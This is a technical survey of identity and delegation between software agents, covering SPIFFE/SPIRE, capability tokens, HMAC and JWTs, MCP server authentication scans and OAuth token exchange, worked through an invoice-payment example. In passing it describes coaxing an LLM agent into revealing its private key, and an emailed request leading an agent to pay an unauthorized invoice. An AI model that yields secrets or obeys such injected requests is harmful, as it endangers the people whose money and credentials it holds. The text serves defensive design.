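# Identity and Attenuable Capability Tokens for Delegation Between Software Agents

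## Identity, authority and delegation between software agents

A software agent is a program that chooses its own steps to complete a task and calls tools, services or other agents. Many agents now use a large language model to choose those steps. Agents also hand work to one another, so by the time a request reaches a bank or a database, it may come from a program that the person who set the task has never heard of, run by a company they have never dealt with. To decide whether to act, the service receiving the request needs to know who is asking and what they are allowed to do.

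Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization checks what they may do. SPIFFE, a set of standards that gives running software an identity other organisations can check, handles authentication. Macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN are token formats that handle authorization. Anyone who holds one of these tokens can attenuate it, which means deriving a new token that grants the same authority or less, and then pass the new token on.

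### A payment in three hops

A small accounting job shows how the two checks can give different results. Ana, who works at a company with bills to pay, is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and answer for its use. She gives the job to O, an orchestrator agent that divides a task among other agents. O passes part of it to B, a bookkeeping agent at another company, and B starts a short-lived agent, C, to make one payment to the supplier Birch.

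| Grant | What the receiver may do | Limit | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to O | Read invoices and pay them | €5,000 | 18:00 |
| O to B | Read Birch's invoices and pay them | €500 | 17:00 |
| B to C | Pay invoice 118 | €420 | 16:10 |

C then calls P, the payment service at Ana's company. P is the enforcement point, which checks the token that comes with the request and allows or refuses the payment. At 15:30 Ana withdraws B's authority. If C's request arrives after that, P should refuse it, even though C's own grant has up to 40 minutes left.

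The three grants form a delegation chain. A(X) is the set of actions, each with its time and amount, that the grants allow agent X to take. Attenuation means that A(C) ⊆ A(B) ⊆ A(O), and that all three sets contain only actions that Ana herself may take.

### Identity is not permission

Suppose C proves conclusively to P that it is C, an agent run by B's company. P still has no grounds for paying, because C's identity includes nothing about invoice 118 or Ana. A list of approved callers wouldn't help, since C was created less than an hour ago and nobody has added it. Proof that Ana's authority passed to C through O and B would be far more useful to P, even if P did not recognize the name "C".

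In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues want services to start by asking "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" instead of "Who are you?" They see identity mainly as a way of finding someone to hold responsible, and they doubt that an agent's own identifier helps much with that. They point out that a driver who has just been rear-ended does not care about the other car's serial number. An agent that runs for seconds cannot be held responsible, so its identity helps only if it can be traced to a person or a company. This seems right about responsibility, but identity also lets a service tie a token to one holder, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

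Ana could get her bills paid most quickly by giving O her own password or access key. O could give it to B, and B to C, and every request would then reach P as if Ana had made it. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, and their example is a night club that admits each member by a secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club cannot tell which of the two came in. Their definition of delegation requires that the grantor can revoke the receiver's permission without revoking any other, and that the record attributes each use of that permission to the receiver.

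Real products often fall between the two. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes how Microsoft Security Copilot connects to outside tools. Three in four of its plugins can use an API key, which is a fixed secret string. An administrator creates a long-lived key, typically under a user or service account, and Copilot sends it in the header of every request. The administrator may well be able to cancel that key without cancelling others, which meets half of the definition. But if the tool's log records only the account behind the key, nobody reading it can tell the agent's actions from the account holder's.

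Forbidding agents to delegate does not solve this. Bucci and colleagues call such bans an anti-pattern, because a holder who may not delegate can still share the secret or relay someone else's requests under its own name. In both cases, the records attribute the other agent's requests to the holder. If O had told B not to involve other agents, B could still have lent C its credential, giving C authority over €500 of payments when it needed €420.

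### Access control lists and capabilities

Most computer systems record permissions in access control lists. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. In its example, Alice and Carol may write to a certain file and Bob may not access it. An access control list is one column of the table, stored with the resource, so the file's list records that Alice and Carol may write to it. A capability system stores the rows instead. Bob holds a list of references, one for each resource he may use. Each reference is a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways.

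Access control lists and capabilities can represent the same table of permissions, but Miller and colleagues argue that they differ in how permissions change, which the table leaves out. To add C to P's access control list, someone with authority over the list must know C's name and remember to remove it later. That is tolerable for employees but unworkable for programs that may run for only minutes. In practice, such lists therefore name user accounts, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's permissions. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program separately, while all capability systems did. With capabilities, B can give C access by passing it a reference, without involving an administrator.

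Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how they handle naming. Under an access control list, a program names a resource, such as a file name or an invoice number, and the system looks up the permission separately. A capability both identifies the resource and grants permission to use it. The problem with separating the two has been known since 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

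The incident took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file named (SYSX)STAT, so the staff had given it a licence to write to any file in its home directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had come across that name entered it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

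The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right, and it had no way to detect this. Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use those. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have meant changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the command did not cover permissions over things other than files.

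Hardy concluded that the compiler acted for two parties and could not keep their authority separate. With capabilities, it would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the customer for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

The same accident is easy to cause with agents. Suppose B holds a general credential for paying invoices, and a supplier emails it asking for payment of invoice 119. If B complies, P sees a valid credential and a valid invoice number, and the payment goes through. Capabilities prevent this only if they are narrow enough. Bucci and colleagues warn that one grant over many resources brings the problem back, since the holder must again name the resource separately. They advise the holder to derive a grant for the single resource first and send that. B's authority has this weakness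 because it covers all of Birch's invoices, while C's covers only invoice 118.

Inside one computer, the operating system stops programs from forging capabilities. Ana's company and B's company share no operating system, so they have to use cryptography to prevent forgery.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same result. A keyed hash mixes in a secret. The standard construction, HMAC, computes a tag t from a secret key K and a message m:

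t = HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. K is first brought to the hash function's block length. Hashing twice prevents an attack on the simpler tag H(K ‖ m). With several common hash functions, somebody who saw that tag could add text to the end of m and compute a valid tag for the longer message without knowing K.

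P could use this to issue O a token reading "pay up to €5,000" along with its tag. When the token comes back, P recomputes the tag and compares the two. If O has changed 5,000 to 50,000, the tags differ. However, checking a tag requires the same key as making one. In *AIP*, a proposal for an agent identity protocol, Prakash (2026) therefore objects to macaroons, which rest on HMAC, on the grounds that every verifier is a potential forger. This matters little while P alone checks the tags, but a good deal if a second company must check them too.

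A public-key signature removes the shared secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature σ = Sign(private key, m) on a message m, but anyone with the public key can check it by running Verify(public key, m, σ). B could sign its grant to C, and P could check the grant without being able to forge one. Signatures take more computation than keyed hashes, and a long chain needs one check per link, so Bucci and colleagues still see a use for hashes where the extra computation is a problem.

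A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a common container for such statements. It has three parts separated by dots: a header naming the algorithm, a payload of claims, and a signature over the other two. Standard claims include the issuer (`iss`), the subject (`sub`), the intended recipient (`aud`) and the expiry time (`exp`), and an application can add its own, such as a spending limit. The signature may be an HMAC tag or a public-key signature. Ordinary signed JWTs are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains one can read it. But nobody can alter it, not even its rightful holder, so O cannot edit a €5,000 JWT into a €500 one for B. As Prakash notes, a narrower JWT has to be a new token, and issuing it breaks the cryptographic link to the old one.

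Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. If C's bearer token turns up in a log file, any reader of the log can present it until it expires at 16:10. Proof of possession prevents this. The issuer writes C's public key into the token, and C uses its private key to sign each request together with the time or a random number from P. P checks the issuer's signature on the token and C's signature on the request. Someone who copies the token can't use it without C's private key, and the time or random number lets P reject replays of old requests.

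Bucci and colleagues expect that a sufficiently clever version of "tell me your secret key" will get an agent built on a language model to reveal its private key. Alan Karp, who edits their report, proposes to keep all secrets from the agent and have a conventional program use them on its behalf. This protects the key, but someone could still persuade the agent to request a payment it should not make, and the conventional program would need its own rules to catch that.

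### What MCP servers check today

Deployed systems lag behind this work. The best-measured are those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which has become a common way for agents to call tools. An MCP server offers a list of tools, and the agent's software picks from it. The original specification did not require servers to authenticate anyone. A March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, a standard under which an authorization server issues access tokens, but operators can still omit authentication.

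In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools, 2,312 (29.00%) relied on static tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully.

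Prakash's claim that a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers found authentication on none of them comes from a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen*. Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication. But it had searched for servers that answer an unauthenticated greeting, so it had largely selected for this result. The scan shows that open servers were easy to find, but it is weak evidence of what share of MCP servers are open.

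The usual source on static keys is *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), an October 2025 analysis by the security company Astrix of over 5,200 open-source server programs. It found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% use OAuth. These are percentages of published programs, and any one program may have no running copies or thousands. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains part of the reliance on static keys. Many of the services that these servers connect to do not support OAuth, so users must supply an API key, often through a configuration file that the host application may store insecurely.

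The newer figures vary widely, mostly because they count different things:

- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found 91.8% without OAuth. That lumps open servers together with those using static keys. The matching figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%.
- Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, sampled two public registries, with data from June 2025. Of 56 reachable servers hosted by the platform Smithery, 53 demanded authentication and none was open; of 20 hosted elsewhere, 7 were open. Platform defaults probably explain much of the gap, though the sample is small and careful operators may prefer such platforms.
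- Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. This is the latest figure, from 2 December 2026, but it comes from a personal blog drawing on one directory's data. It has nothing to do with Skverer's 53%.

Judging from the two large counts, between 40% and 50% of publicly reachable servers seem to lack authentication, though private servers could look quite different. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 exposed services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May, but its scanner had started only on 24 April and its coverage was still expanding. Nine of the 12,520 handled payments, and one of those advertised a tool called CreatePayment.

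### Three tests for a delegation mechanism

Marc Stiegler, a security researcher, has listed the features of sharing that people take for granted in the physical world. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) describes an early list of six features by Stiegler and Karp. Bucci and colleagues list seven. People can delegate without undue delay (dynamic), share only part of what they have (attenuated), pass on what others have passed to them (chained), use permissions from several sources in one request (composable), take a permission back (revocable), say who is responsible for each grant (accountable), and do all this between organisations that do not trust each other.

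Ana's payment needs all of these except composability, since all its permissions come through a single chain of delegation. The others reduce to three questions about P.

One test is whether P can check the whole chain. A mechanism passes if P can verify the grants from Ana to O, from O to B and from B to C without prior contact with B or C. Under a weaker arrangement, P can confirm only that some trusted server issued C a token, and must rely on that server for the earlier steps. This test covers chaining, accountability and the boundary between the two companies.

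Each agent must be able to narrow the authority it passes on. O must be able to limit its authority to Birch, €500 and 17:00, and B must be able to limit that further to one invoice. Some token formats can express "may make payments" and nothing finer. It also matters whether the holder can narrow a token offline or must wait for a server to do it. Narrowing does not prevent C from paying invoice 118 if the invoice is fake, because paying it is within C's grant.

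How soon a withdrawal takes effect depends on what P checks. If P checks only expiry times, Ana's withdrawal at 15:30 leaves C with access until 16:10 and B until 17:00, and B can use those 90 minutes to start replacements for C. If P checks a current list of withdrawn grants at every request, the delay is only the time Ana's update takes to reach the list, but P then depends on the list being reachable. The withdrawal should also stop B and everything downstream of B without stopping O. If they had all been using Ana's own API key, she could have stopped B only by cancelling the key, which would have stopped O too.

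## SPIFFE: attested workload identity and federated trust domains

SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each running program, which its standards call a workload, a name and a short-lived credential that proves the name. O, B, C and P are all workloads, as are databases and web servers. Under older practice, each program had a password or an API key, and somebody had to put that secret where the program could find it and replace it from time to time. SPIFFE replaces that secret with a credential that the infrastructure issues after checking facts the machine already records about the program, such as which user started it.

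### Names and trust domains

A SPIFFE ID has the general form of a web address:

spiffe://trust-domain-name/path

A trust domain is a set of workloads whose identities come from one authority with one set of root keys. SPIFFE's identity specification allows only lower-case letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores in a trust domain's name. The path that follows the name in an identity has similar rules but may include capitals, and the administrator decides what it means. No registry assigns trust domain names, so two organisations can pick the same one. Each domain could still operate alone, but the two could not check each other's identities. SPIFFE therefore advises operators to base the name on an internet domain name they own.

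With one trust domain for each company, the programs in the payment task might have these IDs:

- P: `spiffe://ana-co.example/payments/api`
- O: `spiffe://ana-co.example/agents/orchestrator`
- B: `spiffe://books.example/agents/bookkeeper`
- C: `spiffe://books.example/agents/payer`

B's company could have given C the path `/agents/bookkeeper/payer` to suggest that C works for B, but the standard gives that nesting no meaning, so P could not treat it as evidence that B created C.

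### From start-up to the first authenticated call

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, has a server for each trust domain and a background program, called the SPIRE Agent, on every machine that runs workloads. Despite its name, the SPIRE Agent is not an autonomous agent.

An administrator at B's company first writes a registration entry for C. As SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains, an entry holds a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors, and a parent ID. The selectors are properties the program must have, such as running under the user account `payer`. The parent ID ties the entry to particular machines. Suppose that C will run on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out what follows:

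1. The daemon starts, obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server confirms the document with AWS and issues the daemon an identity of its own. This is node attestation.
3. The daemon downloads the registration entries for its machine and asks the server to sign a certificate for each. It keeps the signed certificates in a cache.
4. C starts and asks the daemon for its identity through a local socket. It presents no password or key.
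5. The daemon gets C's process ID from the operating system and looks up the process's properties, such as its user account, its file path or its Kubernetes service account. This is workload attestation.
6. The daemon compares those properties with the registration entries and gives C the matching certificate from the cache.
7. C opens an encrypted connection to P. Each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

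The certificate is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). In SPIRE it lasts one hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by CNCF, which hosts the project. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* shows that the daemon replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, so a workload that runs for days always has an unexpired one.

C can ask for its identity without logging in because the daemon relies on the operating system to report which process is asking. According to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), this only works if the daemon and its workloads share a machine, which is a design requirement of SPIRE. Whoever controls the machine's operating system can therefore obtain the identity of any workload registered to run there.

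Attestation also covers only how a program was launched. If C pays a fake invoice because of an email, C is still running under the right account from the right file, so it keeps its SVID. The method also distinguishes only between processes. If an agent framework runs B and C in a single process, SPIRE would give both the same identity, whatever the framework calls them.

### X.509, JWT and WIT

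An SVID can take three forms. The X.509 form is the kind of certificate that websites use, with the SPIFFE ID in one of its name fields. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* allows exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate, partly because a workload with two names would complicate audit and authorization. The certificate contains C's public key, so P can demand proof that C possesses the matching private key.

The JWT form is a bearer token. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires each token to have an intended recipient and an expiry time, but these cannot prevent replay. If C's token named both P and a reporting service as recipients, the reporting service could send the same token to P and impersonate C. *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, by a sales engineer at Teleport, which sells a SPIFFE-compatible product, attributes this weakness to a decision to stay compatible with existing JWT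 software. A 2023 proposal to bind these tokens to a key has not been merged.

The Workload Identity Token (WIT) fixes the problem with a new format, a JWT that contains the workload's public key. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* requires a service to reject the token unless the sender also proves possession of the private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is defining a separate token for that proof.

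| | X.509 | JWT | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to a key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authenticates | A connection | Whoever presents it | A single request |
| Usual lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Names its recipient | No | Yes | No, the proof does |

C should use X.509 if it connects to P directly. If a proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens another, P won't see C's certificate, but it can still receive a WIT, which travels with the request. Few systems can use WITs yet. SPIFFE still classes the format as incubating, and SPIRE treats it as an experimental feature that is off by default. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* lists all three forms, but its specification for trust bundles, the files in which a domain publishes its public keys, still names only X.509 and JWT. Software that follows the bundle specification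 must ignore keys of an unknown type. If B's company issued only WITs, such software would have no usable keys and would reject every identity from `books.example`.

### Whether copies of an agent should share an ID

If B starts forty payers for forty invoices, all from the same file and under the same user account, they match one registration entry and share the ID path `/agents/payer`. SPIFFE's own examples also share IDs this way: `spiffe://staging.example.com/payments/web-fe` names a service, however many copies of it are running. Sharing an ID keeps P's rules short and lets the daemon have the SVID ready before any copy starts. But P's log would not show which payer made a payment, and B's company could not cut off one payer without cutting off the rest.

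Copies of a workload may share a key as well as a name. SPIFFE permits an issuer to give copies on one host the same WIT, or different WITs with the same key. SPIRE's daemon hands out X.509 certificates from its cache, so copies on one machine probably share those keys too. Sharing keys undermines proof of possession. If B binds its €420 grant to C's key and 39 other payers hold that key, any of them can use the grant.

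B's company could instead register an ID for each copy, such as `/agents/payer/118`. Software can do this automatically. Documentation from Istio, a system that manages traffic between services, describes a controller that adds an entry for each new Kubernetes pod that matches a rule. Alternatively, the copies could keep the shared ID and each generate its own key pair, and B would bind the grant to that key pair. P would identify the kind of program from the SVID and the individual copy from the key in the grant. This seems the better default for agents that run for minutes, because it needs no new entry for each copy and the grant has to be specific to C anyway.

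### Federation between two companies

An SVID from `books.example` means nothing to P until P has that domain's public keys. Federation is the arrangement by which one trust domain obtains and updates the trust bundle of another. Under SPIFFE's federation specification, an administrator at Ana's company must configure three parameters:

- the web address of the bundle, for example `https://books.example/bundle.json`
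- the profile, which determines how to authenticate the server at that address
- the name of the trust domain, here `books.example`

The administrator must supply the trust domain's name because a bundle does not contain it, and software must not guess it from the address. Suppose B's company kept its bundle on a shared web host, at `https://host.example/books/bundle.json`. Software that took the name from the address would file those keys under `host.example`, and B's company could then issue identities in the hosting company's name.

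The `https_web` profile authenticates the server with an ordinary website certificate from a public certificate authority. The `https_spiffe` profile uses an X.509 SVID instead, which removes the dependence on public authorities but requires Ana's company to have the server's SPIFFE ID and a current bundle before the first connection.

The AGNTCY project runs a directory of agents and federates its members through SPIRE. Its *Federation Bundle Profiles* estimates that set-up takes 30 minutes for `https_web` and 45 for `https_spiffe`, and recommends `https_web` unless an organisation has particular constraints, such as a network cut off from the internet. With `https_spiffe`, federation breaks if a domain changes its keys before its partner has updated the first bundle.

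AGNTCY's advice on sending the first bundle is unsafe. AGNTCY describes the bundle as safe to send over untrusted channels, and one of its sample commands downloads it with certificate checking switched off. The bundle contains no secrets, but an attacker who replaced it in transit could supply their own keys and impersonate the whole domain. SPIFFE warns that a federation's configuration is highly sensitive to tampering and gives email as an example of a poor channel.

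Each federation relationship runs in one direction, so Ana's company needs the keys of `books.example` for P to check C, and B's company needs the keys of `ana-co.example` for C to check that it has reached the real P. In SPIRE, a workload's registration entry must also name the foreign domain; P receives the `books.example` bundle only if its own entry lists that domain, as SPIFFE's *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* shows. An administrator can therefore let the payment service recognize outside agents without letting the payroll database do the same.

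### Changing keys without an outage

Trust domains replace their signing keys every few weeks or even days, so federated partners have to keep downloading updated key bundles. Each bundle can include a refresh hint, the number of seconds a partner should wait between downloads. SPIFFE recommends five minutes if the hint is missing. It also recommends that a domain publish a new key three to five refresh intervals before using it.

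Let r be the refresh interval, L the lead time, m the number of downloads that fail, and d the time Ana's company needs to pass a new bundle on to P. In the worst case, Ana's company downloaded the bundle just before the new key appeared. P then has the key in time if

(m + 1)r + d ≤ L

Suppose B's company wants to start signing with a new key at 15:00. With r at 5 minutes, L should be 15 to 25 minutes, so the company should publish the key between 14:35 and 14:45. If it publishes at 14:45, Ana's company can miss one download and still have five minutes to update P, but missing two leaves no time. Publishing at 14:35 leaves ten minutes even after two missed downloads.

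The old key has to stay in the bundle until the last SVID it signed has expired. If that SVID is a one-hour certificate signed at 14:59, the key has to stay until 15:59. Removing it earlier would make P reject workloads whose SVIDs are still valid.

If a key is stolen, B's company would want to remove it at once, despite the disruption. P would still trust the thief's forgeries until its next download, up to five minutes later, plus d. Longer refresh intervals extend this exposure. The example in SPIFFE's bundle specification has a refresh hint of 2,419,200 seconds, or 28 days, so a partner could trust a stolen key for that long. The same example publishes a replacement certificate 45 days before the old one expires, which is at most 1.6 intervals, while the federation specification recommends three to five. AGNTCY's sample bundle has a refresh hint of 450,000 seconds, a little over five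 days. Both bundles are only illustrations, but administrators often copy such examples.

### Why bundles must stay separate

Ana's company now holds two bundles, its own and that of `books.example`, and SPIFFE forbids merging them. P should accept an SVID only if its signature verifies under a key in the bundle for the trust domain named in its SPIFFE ID. If P pooled the bundles, it would accept a signature that verified under a key from either one. B's company could then sign a certificate for `spiffe://ana-co.example/agents/orchestrator`, and P would mistake its holder for O.

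The mistake is easy to make because web browsers pool their root certificates, and any authority in the pool can normally certify any site. The network proxy Envoy avoids it by choosing the bundle before checking the signature. In the example in Envoy's *SPIFFE Certificate Validator (proto)*, the proxy rejects a certificate that has a `foo.com` identity but is signed by `envoy.com`.

### Finding the keys of an unknown domain

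Manual configuration suits two companies with a contract, but not a payment service that may receive requests from agents at hundreds of companies, some of which it has never dealt with. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a way to find the keys from the domain name alone. The draft, dated July 2026, is a submission to the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE).

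When P receives an SVID from `books.example`, it would fetch `https://books.example/.well-known/wimse-trust-domain`. The file there must repeat the domain name exactly and give the address of the bundle, which P would then download. P authenticates both servers with ordinary website certificates. If the lookup fails, P must not try a parent domain, because whoever runs `example.com` does not necessarily run `prod.example.com`. Keys that an administrator has configured always take precedence over discovered ones.

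A forged SVID that names `books.example` would fail verification, because P would check it against the real company's keys. But someone who takes over the internet domain itself, perhaps after its registration lapses, could impersonate every workload in it. Attackers could also send P many SVIDs with invented domain names to make it perform pointless lookups, so the draft recommends rate limits.

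Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho stress that "discovery is not trust". Anyone can buy a domain name and publish keys, so a successful lookup shows only that C belongs to whoever controls `books.example`. The draft would let P authenticate an agent from a company that Ana's company has never heard of, which SPIFFE federation cannot do today.

### What an SVID leaves out

*Federating Trust Perimeters* notes that SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", so permissions must come from elsewhere. An access control list that lets `/agents/payer` make payments would give every payer the same authority over every invoice.

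The JWT and WIT forms can carry extra claims, so B's company could try to write "may pay €420 for invoice 118" into C's SVID. SPIFFE advises caution, partly because a permission in an SVID remains in force until the SVID expires, even if somebody withdraws it earlier. The two companies may also interpret a claim such as "admin" differently. The most serious problem is that the SPIRE server at B's company, which signs the SVID, has no authority over Ana's money. SPIFFE's identity specification describes a similar case, in which one domain's SVID contains a claim that a customer approved a request for data held in another domain. An attacker who compromises the first domain, or a dishonest employee there, can claim any customer's approval.

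The holder of an SVID also cannot make a narrower one from it. SPIFFE forbids a workload's X.509 certificate from signing other certificates, and P must reject any certificate presented as an identity if it can sign others. To get a narrower SVID for C, B has to ask its company's SPIRE server, which will issue only what the registration entries allow. An SVID can still help with delegation indirectly, for instance by authenticating an agent to an OAuth authorization server, as IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) proposes.

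Some products add their own delegation. Teleport lets one identity obtain a credential for another role and records the first identity in the certificate. But that credential cannot be used to obtain another, so Teleport does not seem to fit a task that passes from Ana to O, B and C.

### Ending an identity

SPIFFE has no standard way to announce that a single SVID is no longer valid. The available methods differ in who can use them and how much access they cut off. The delays below assume one-hour certificates and a five-minute refresh interval.

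| Method | Who can use it | What P stops accepting | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | Nobody needs to act | One SVID, though SPIRE will normally have replaced it | Up to 60 minutes |
| Delete C's registration entry | B's company | Every copy that matches the entry | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Remove all keys from the published bundle | B's company | Every workload at B's company | Up to 5 minutes, plus distribution |
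| Delete the local copy of the bundle | Ana's company | Every workload at B's company | Distribution only |

Deleting the registration entry takes effect slowly because it only prevents renewal. The daemon checks with the server every five seconds, so C can soon no longer get a new certificate. But SPIRE renews certificates at half their lifetime, so C's current one has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and P cannot detect the deletion.

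Ana's company can act on its own only by dropping the bundle of `books.example` and no longer downloading new copies, or the bundle will return. This works quickly, but it shuts out every program at B's company, including any that handle unrelated work. That is far too broad for Ana's withdrawal at 15:30, since she wants to end B's authority over her invoices but still accepts its identity.

Some implementations go further than the standard. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* describes signed lists of revoked X.509 SVIDs, which could invalidate a single certificate before it expires. A service has to support these lists explicitly, so they would help only if P did. WITs can include a unique number that could identify a revoked token, but SPIFFE defines no way to distribute WIT revocations.

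### Is SPIRE too slow for short-lived agents?

Prakash objects that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure and that issuing X.509 certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. The claim about speed is doubtful for agents that share an ID, because SPIRE signs their certificates in advance. A new copy of such an agent needs only a local check of its process and a cached certificate.

Giving each copy its own ID can add a delay. If B's company creates the registration entry when C starts, the daemon may not pick it up until its next check with the server, up to five seconds later, and the server must then sign a certificate. A five-second wait matters little to an agent that has most of an hour to pay an invoice, but it would take up half the running time of a ten-second agent. JWT SVIDs also involve the server more often, because SPIRE signs them on demand.

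Cryptography accounts for almost none of the delay. In benchmarks on an eight-core machine, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 0.10 milliseconds to create a signature with ECDSA, a common algorithm, and 0.09 milliseconds to check one. Attestation can take far longer if it relies on evidence from the processor. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured 8.3 seconds to attest a platform this way, 15.6 seconds for a model and 1.6 seconds for an agent, although caching would cut much of that time. Those figures come from a system with stronger guarantees than SPIRE, whose usual workload attestation only queries the operating system or Kubernetes.

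*CRISP* (2024), a study of protected storage for cloud software, tested SPIRE itself. Each daemon in its experiment handled 9,000 SVID entries, and the number of certificates signed kept rising as more daemons became active. With 25 daemons, adding servers beyond ten brought no further gain. The experiment is good evidence that SPIRE can renew certificates in bulk, but it measured only throughput. For a new agent, the wait for its first certificate is what matters, and none of these studies timed it.

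The objection about infrastructure is stronger. As rough guidelines, SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* suggests two servers with one processor core each for ten daemons and ten workloads, and eight servers with 16 cores each for 5,000 daemons and 10,000 workloads. The database is usually the bottleneck, because every daemon checks in every five seconds. For 5,000 daemons, that is 1,000 checks a second even when nothing has changed.

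Prakash also lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as production users, so large companies can evidently run SPIFFE at scale. This is weaker evidence that it would suit a small bookkeeping firm or agents that run for only seconds. Teleport's engineer reports that many SPIRE trials go well but never grow into full deployments, because teams must run a database, keep registration entries up to date and coordinate with colleagues they do not know. Teleport sells an alternative and so has an interest in this claim, but SPIFFE's own sizing advice points to some of the same difficulties.

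Smaller organisations can use a lighter alternative to SPIRE. HashiCorp's *SPIFFE secrets engine* lets Vault, a widely used store for passwords and keys, issue JWT SVIDs to programs that have already logged in to it. If B's company used Vault this way, C would hold a bearer token and would need another credential to log in to it.

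## OAuth token exchange: a server narrows each delegation

An SVID lets P recognise C, but P also needs evidence that C may pay invoice 118 for Ana. OAuth 2.0 can supply that evidence. It is the usual standard for letting an application act for a user, and it has four roles. Ana is the resource owner, whose money would pay the invoice. O is the client, a program that requests permission to act for her. P is the resource server, which carries out the action. S is the authorization server, run by Ana's company, which decides what O may do and issues an access token for it. The token's scope is a list of short strings, such as `invoices:read` and `invoices:pay`, and the service defines what they mean.

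In the ordinary OAuth flow, O asks S for certain scopes, Ana approves, and O presents the resulting token to P. This covers only the grant from Ana to O. The grants to B and C require an OAuth extension called token exchange.

### What B sends to the server

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined the extension in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020. A client sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a different one. To get a token for C, B would authenticate itself to S and send these fields:

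| Field | B's value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | The fixed identifier for token exchange | States the kind of request |
| `subject_token` | B's access token, with Ana as subject | Identifies the party on whose behalf B asks |
| `actor_token` | C's JWT SVID | Identifies the party that will use the new token |
| `audience` | `payments` | Names the service that will receive the token |
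| `resource` | `https://pay.ana-co.example` | Gives that service's address |
| `scope` | `invoices:pay` | Lists the permissions requested |

Other fields give the type of each token. S checks both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token and its lifetime. S must also return the scope if it differs from what B requested. S can check C's SVID only if the two companies have federated.

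If B leaves out `actor_token`, the new token names only Ana, and the result is impersonation. Even if B includes it, S's policy decides whether the new token names both parties.

A request that lists several scopes and several services covers every combination of them. If B listed `invoices:read` and `invoices:pay` for both P and an invoice archive, it would request four permissions, including one to pay invoices at the archive.

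The agent giving the authority should make the exchange, as B does for C, although it then needs a credential from the receiver. In the RFC's main example, a service receives a token with a request and exchanges it for one that suits the next service. If O and B worked that way, O would send B its €5,000 token and rely on B to exchange it for a €500 one. B could instead keep and use the €5,000 token if it were a bearer token.

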